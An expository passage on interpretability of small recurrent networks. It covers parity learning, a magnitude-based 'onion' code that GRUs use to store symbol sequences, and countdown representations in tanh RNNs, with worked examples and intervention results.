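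A GRU may also fail to learn parity even if it has the capacity. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a 128-unit GRU read a stream of bits, chose about half of them itself, and received a reward only if the final number of ones was even. After the network was trained with a basic reinforcement-learning method, a linear probe recovered parity only 1 to 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common answer. A stronger method raised this margin to between 13 and 20 points, compared with about 46 points when the network was trained directly on parity. The paper suggests that this happens because one later random bit makes odd and even equally likely, which hides the effect of an early choice from the final reward.

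A network may also answer correctly before it has anything like a parity unit. The parity network that van Rossem and Saxe trained could fit its training sequences just before its hidden states merged, without needing any unit that flips consistently. They say the states merged because the network's functions are smooth, so moving one state towards a nearby state that needs the same output can be the fastest way to reduce the error.

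A search of single units would find the hand-built unit if it tested for parity. A researcher who tested only for a response that rises or falls with the count would miss the unit and wrongly conclude that the network kept no summary of the 1s it had read.

### Nine symbols in one state

A network that has to repeat a sequence must store which symbol came at each position. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to read one to nine symbols, chosen at random from 30, and then reproduce them in order after a start signal. While reproducing the sequence, the network received each output as its next input. They trained five networks of each size and tested three explanations of how the networks stored the sequence.

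The first explanation was that each position has its own subspace. The researchers searched for these subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search that also learned how many rotated coordinates to assign to each position. They then replaced the coordinates for a random selection of positions with values from another run, and counted the replacement as successful only if the network produced exactly the intended mixture of the two sequences.

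The second explanation was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols. Pairs are useful when the network receives its own outputs, because it can find a stored pair that starts with the latest output and produce the pair's second symbol. The third explanation was that every position uses the same directions, and the size of a symbol's contribution indicates its position in the sequence. The table gives the share of correct repetitions without edits, followed by the success rate of the edits based on each explanation.

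| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Size shows position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks could repeat nearly every sequence, but the edits to subspaces almost never worked. Only the edit based on size explains how these networks repeated the sequences.

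### How closing gates create a code of sizes

In the 1,024-unit networks, the update gates of different units shut sharply at different positions, so each group of units kept the values it held when its gates shut. In the 64-unit networks, all the update gates closed together and gradually as the sequence went on.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose every gate is at 0.4 for the first symbol, 0.16 for the second and 0.064 for the third, and each candidate depends only on the current symbol. Each symbol enters with the weight of its own gate, and the later gates then shrink it slightly:

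```
first symbol:   0.4 × (1 − 0.16) × (1 − 0.064) = 0.314
second symbol:  0.16 × (1 − 0.064)             = 0.150
third symbol:   0.064
```

Take a unit whose candidate is 0.9 for symbol A and −0.9 for symbol B. After three symbols, its value is:

| Sequence | A A A | A A B | A B A | A B B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.475 | 0.360 | 0.206 | 0.091 |

The four sequences that start with B give the same four values with the opposite sign. All eight sequences have different values, so this unit holds all three symbols. If all eight are equally common, its correlations with the first, second and third symbols are 0.89, 0.42 and 0.18.

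Copying the unit's value from another run replaces all three symbols. To change only the second symbol of A A B, an experimenter must subtract 2 × 0.9 × 0.150, or 0.27, which gives the value for A B B. The same change at the third position would need a shift less than half as large.

Using more units doesn't separate the positions. Let e(x) be the pattern of values that symbol x produces across the units. The state is then

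```
h = 0.314·e(x_1) + 0.150·e(x_2) + 0.064·e(x_3)
```

The vector for a given symbol points in the same direction at every position and differs only in length. A direction that responds to the identity of the symbol at one position therefore also responds to the symbols at the other positions, so no rotation can give each position its own axis.

The network can still read the sequence in order because the first symbol dominates the state. Csordás and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model in which each symbol's contribution is 0.4 times the size of the previous one. All later contributions add up to less than 0.67 of the current one, so the output layer can identify the largest. The model then receives that symbol as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. They call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time.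 By the ninth symbol, a symbol's contribution has shrunk to 0.4^8, or about 0.0007, of the first.

Their edit for trained GRUs follows the same idea. It learns a pattern e for each symbol and four numbers for each unit (g, γ, β and b), which set how the size changes with position j:

```
scale_j = g·γ^j + β·j + b
h_new   = h + scale_j ⊙ (e(new symbol) − e(old symbol))
```

The edit's accuracy fell to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which prevented the edit from learning how the scale changes with position.

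### How strong the evidence for the size code is

Probes of the 64-unit networks support the explanation. A linear probe that read the whole sequence from the final state at once was right 1% of the time, and a more flexible neural network was right 4% of the time. A newly trained GRU decoder scored 98% when it received its own outputs and 25% when it did not. The hidden state therefore contained the sequence, but a decoder had to remove one symbol before it could read the next.

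The training set-up also affected which code the networks learned. Csordás and colleagues trained other 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while responding. These networks repeated every sequence correctly, and a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 89% of the time. Edits to pairs succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 41% for the edit based on size. A small GRU can therefore store nine symbols mostly linearly, and does so when it can't remove them one by one.

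The edit's success alone does not identify the code. The edit also worked in 94% of cases at 1,024 units, where separate subspaces explained the behaviour perfectly. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate gates that shut one after another by combining different rates of decay across the units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a broader problem. Flexible non-linear maps reached near-perfect intervention scores throughout a network's training, while the scores of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely. The edit for GRUs is much more constrained than such non-linear maps, as the 21% control shows. The case for the size code in small networks rests on that control, the gates, the probes and the failure of the linear edits.

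*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the result among several counterexamples to the strong claim that networks store everything along directions. But the result may not carry over to bits. Giving 30 symbols separate directions at nine positions would take 270 directions, far more than a 64-unit state can keep independent. With only two symbols, one direction per position is enough, so a GRU of the same size has less need to reuse directions.

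Searching only single units would probably have worked in the largest networks, because it could have found the groups of units that froze at each position. In the smallest networks, the best units would have looked like noisy memories of the first symbol. The experimenter might have concluded that the network had forgotten most of the sequence, although it could repeat sequences with few errors.

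### Steps remaining before the network stops

Dräger trained five tanh networks, not GRUs, with 128 units each to copy an eight-symbol sequence two, three or four times. This task also requires storing a sequence, but the network must stop after the correct number of copies as well. After the instruction that gives the number of copies, every input is zero, so the hidden state alone determines when the network produces its end marker. All five networks stopped at the right step on 512 new sequences.

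If the state holds the number of steps remaining, it should be the same for any two runs with the same sequence and number remaining, even if their original instructions differed. For example, a network has two copies left after finishing two of four or one of three. Dräger compared such states at every position in the copy. Their average distance was 0.165 of the distance between states one copy apart, but the ratio reached 0.862 at the worst combination of count and position.

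The countdown is hard to see in the raw states because the symbol being produced dominates the largest principal components. Dräger removed this effect by subtracting each symbol's average state. A linear readout from the first two components of what remained explained 73% to 98% of the variance in the number of steps left, depending on the network. In each network, this readout did better than those from all 32 randomly chosen planes.

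To test whether the network uses this information, Dräger learned an edit that removes one copy. On 256 sequences, he paired the state at the start of a copy with the state at the same step under an instruction for one fewer copy. He then fitted a map from the first state to the second:

```
h_new = h + average change + M · (h − average h)
```

The matrix M lets the change depend on the current state. Dräger applied the map to new sequences and let the unchanged network continue. In 94.4% of them, the network stopped one copy early and produced every earlier symbol correctly. The table compares this edit with three controls.

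| Edit | Stopped at the intended step | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Average change only | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Target states shuffled across sequences | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| State replaced by the average target | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0% |

Much of the edit is therefore a shift that is the same for every sequence. The two controls that broke the link between the state and its sequence reduced the accuracy of the copied symbols to about chance (6% for 16 possible symbols). The network still stopped at the intended time in about half of cases, which suggests that the countdown is partly preserved even when the stored sequence is lost. The fitted map acts on all 128 units, so it doesn't isolate the countdown as a separate variable.

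Individual units still affect how the countdown advances. Dräger tracked the difference between two runs on the same sequence with different instructions. At each step, the recurrent weights mix this difference across units, and tanh then shrinks it by a different factor in each unit. When he recalculated the final copy with these factors shuffled among the units, only 1.0% of the reconstructed outputs were correct. When he instead used each unit's average factor at that step from other sequences, 85.9% were correct. So each unit has its own schedule of shrinkage factors, which is largely the same for every sequence. This test is weaker than the edit because Dräger decoded the recalculated states without feeding them back into the network.

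The shared states may also depend on the range of counts. Dräger trained five more networks on one to six copies, and four of them learned every count. Two of the four had the same organisation and responded to the same edit at every count. In the other two, states at high counts still depended heavily on the original instruction.

Dräger also trained linear state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose updates have no tanh. In his models, each update rotates 64 pairs of coordinates, each pair by its own fixed angle. He again took the difference between runs with different instructions, but this time rotated it by a random angle within each pair. This didn't change the size of the difference in any pair. The model still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly, but it stopped at the intended step in only 1.5% to 4.7% of cases. The stopping time depended on how the pairs lined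 up with each other, and measuring the size of the signal in each pair separately would not reveal this.

Dräger did not test gated networks. The nearest evidence for GRUs comes from Lee and colleagues, who found a group of counting units whose activations rose steadily until a word was due. In Dräger's tanh networks, a search limited to single units would probably have found units that followed the symbol being copied. Unless the experimenter first removed the symbol's effect, they could have concluded that the network stored the sequence but not when to stop.
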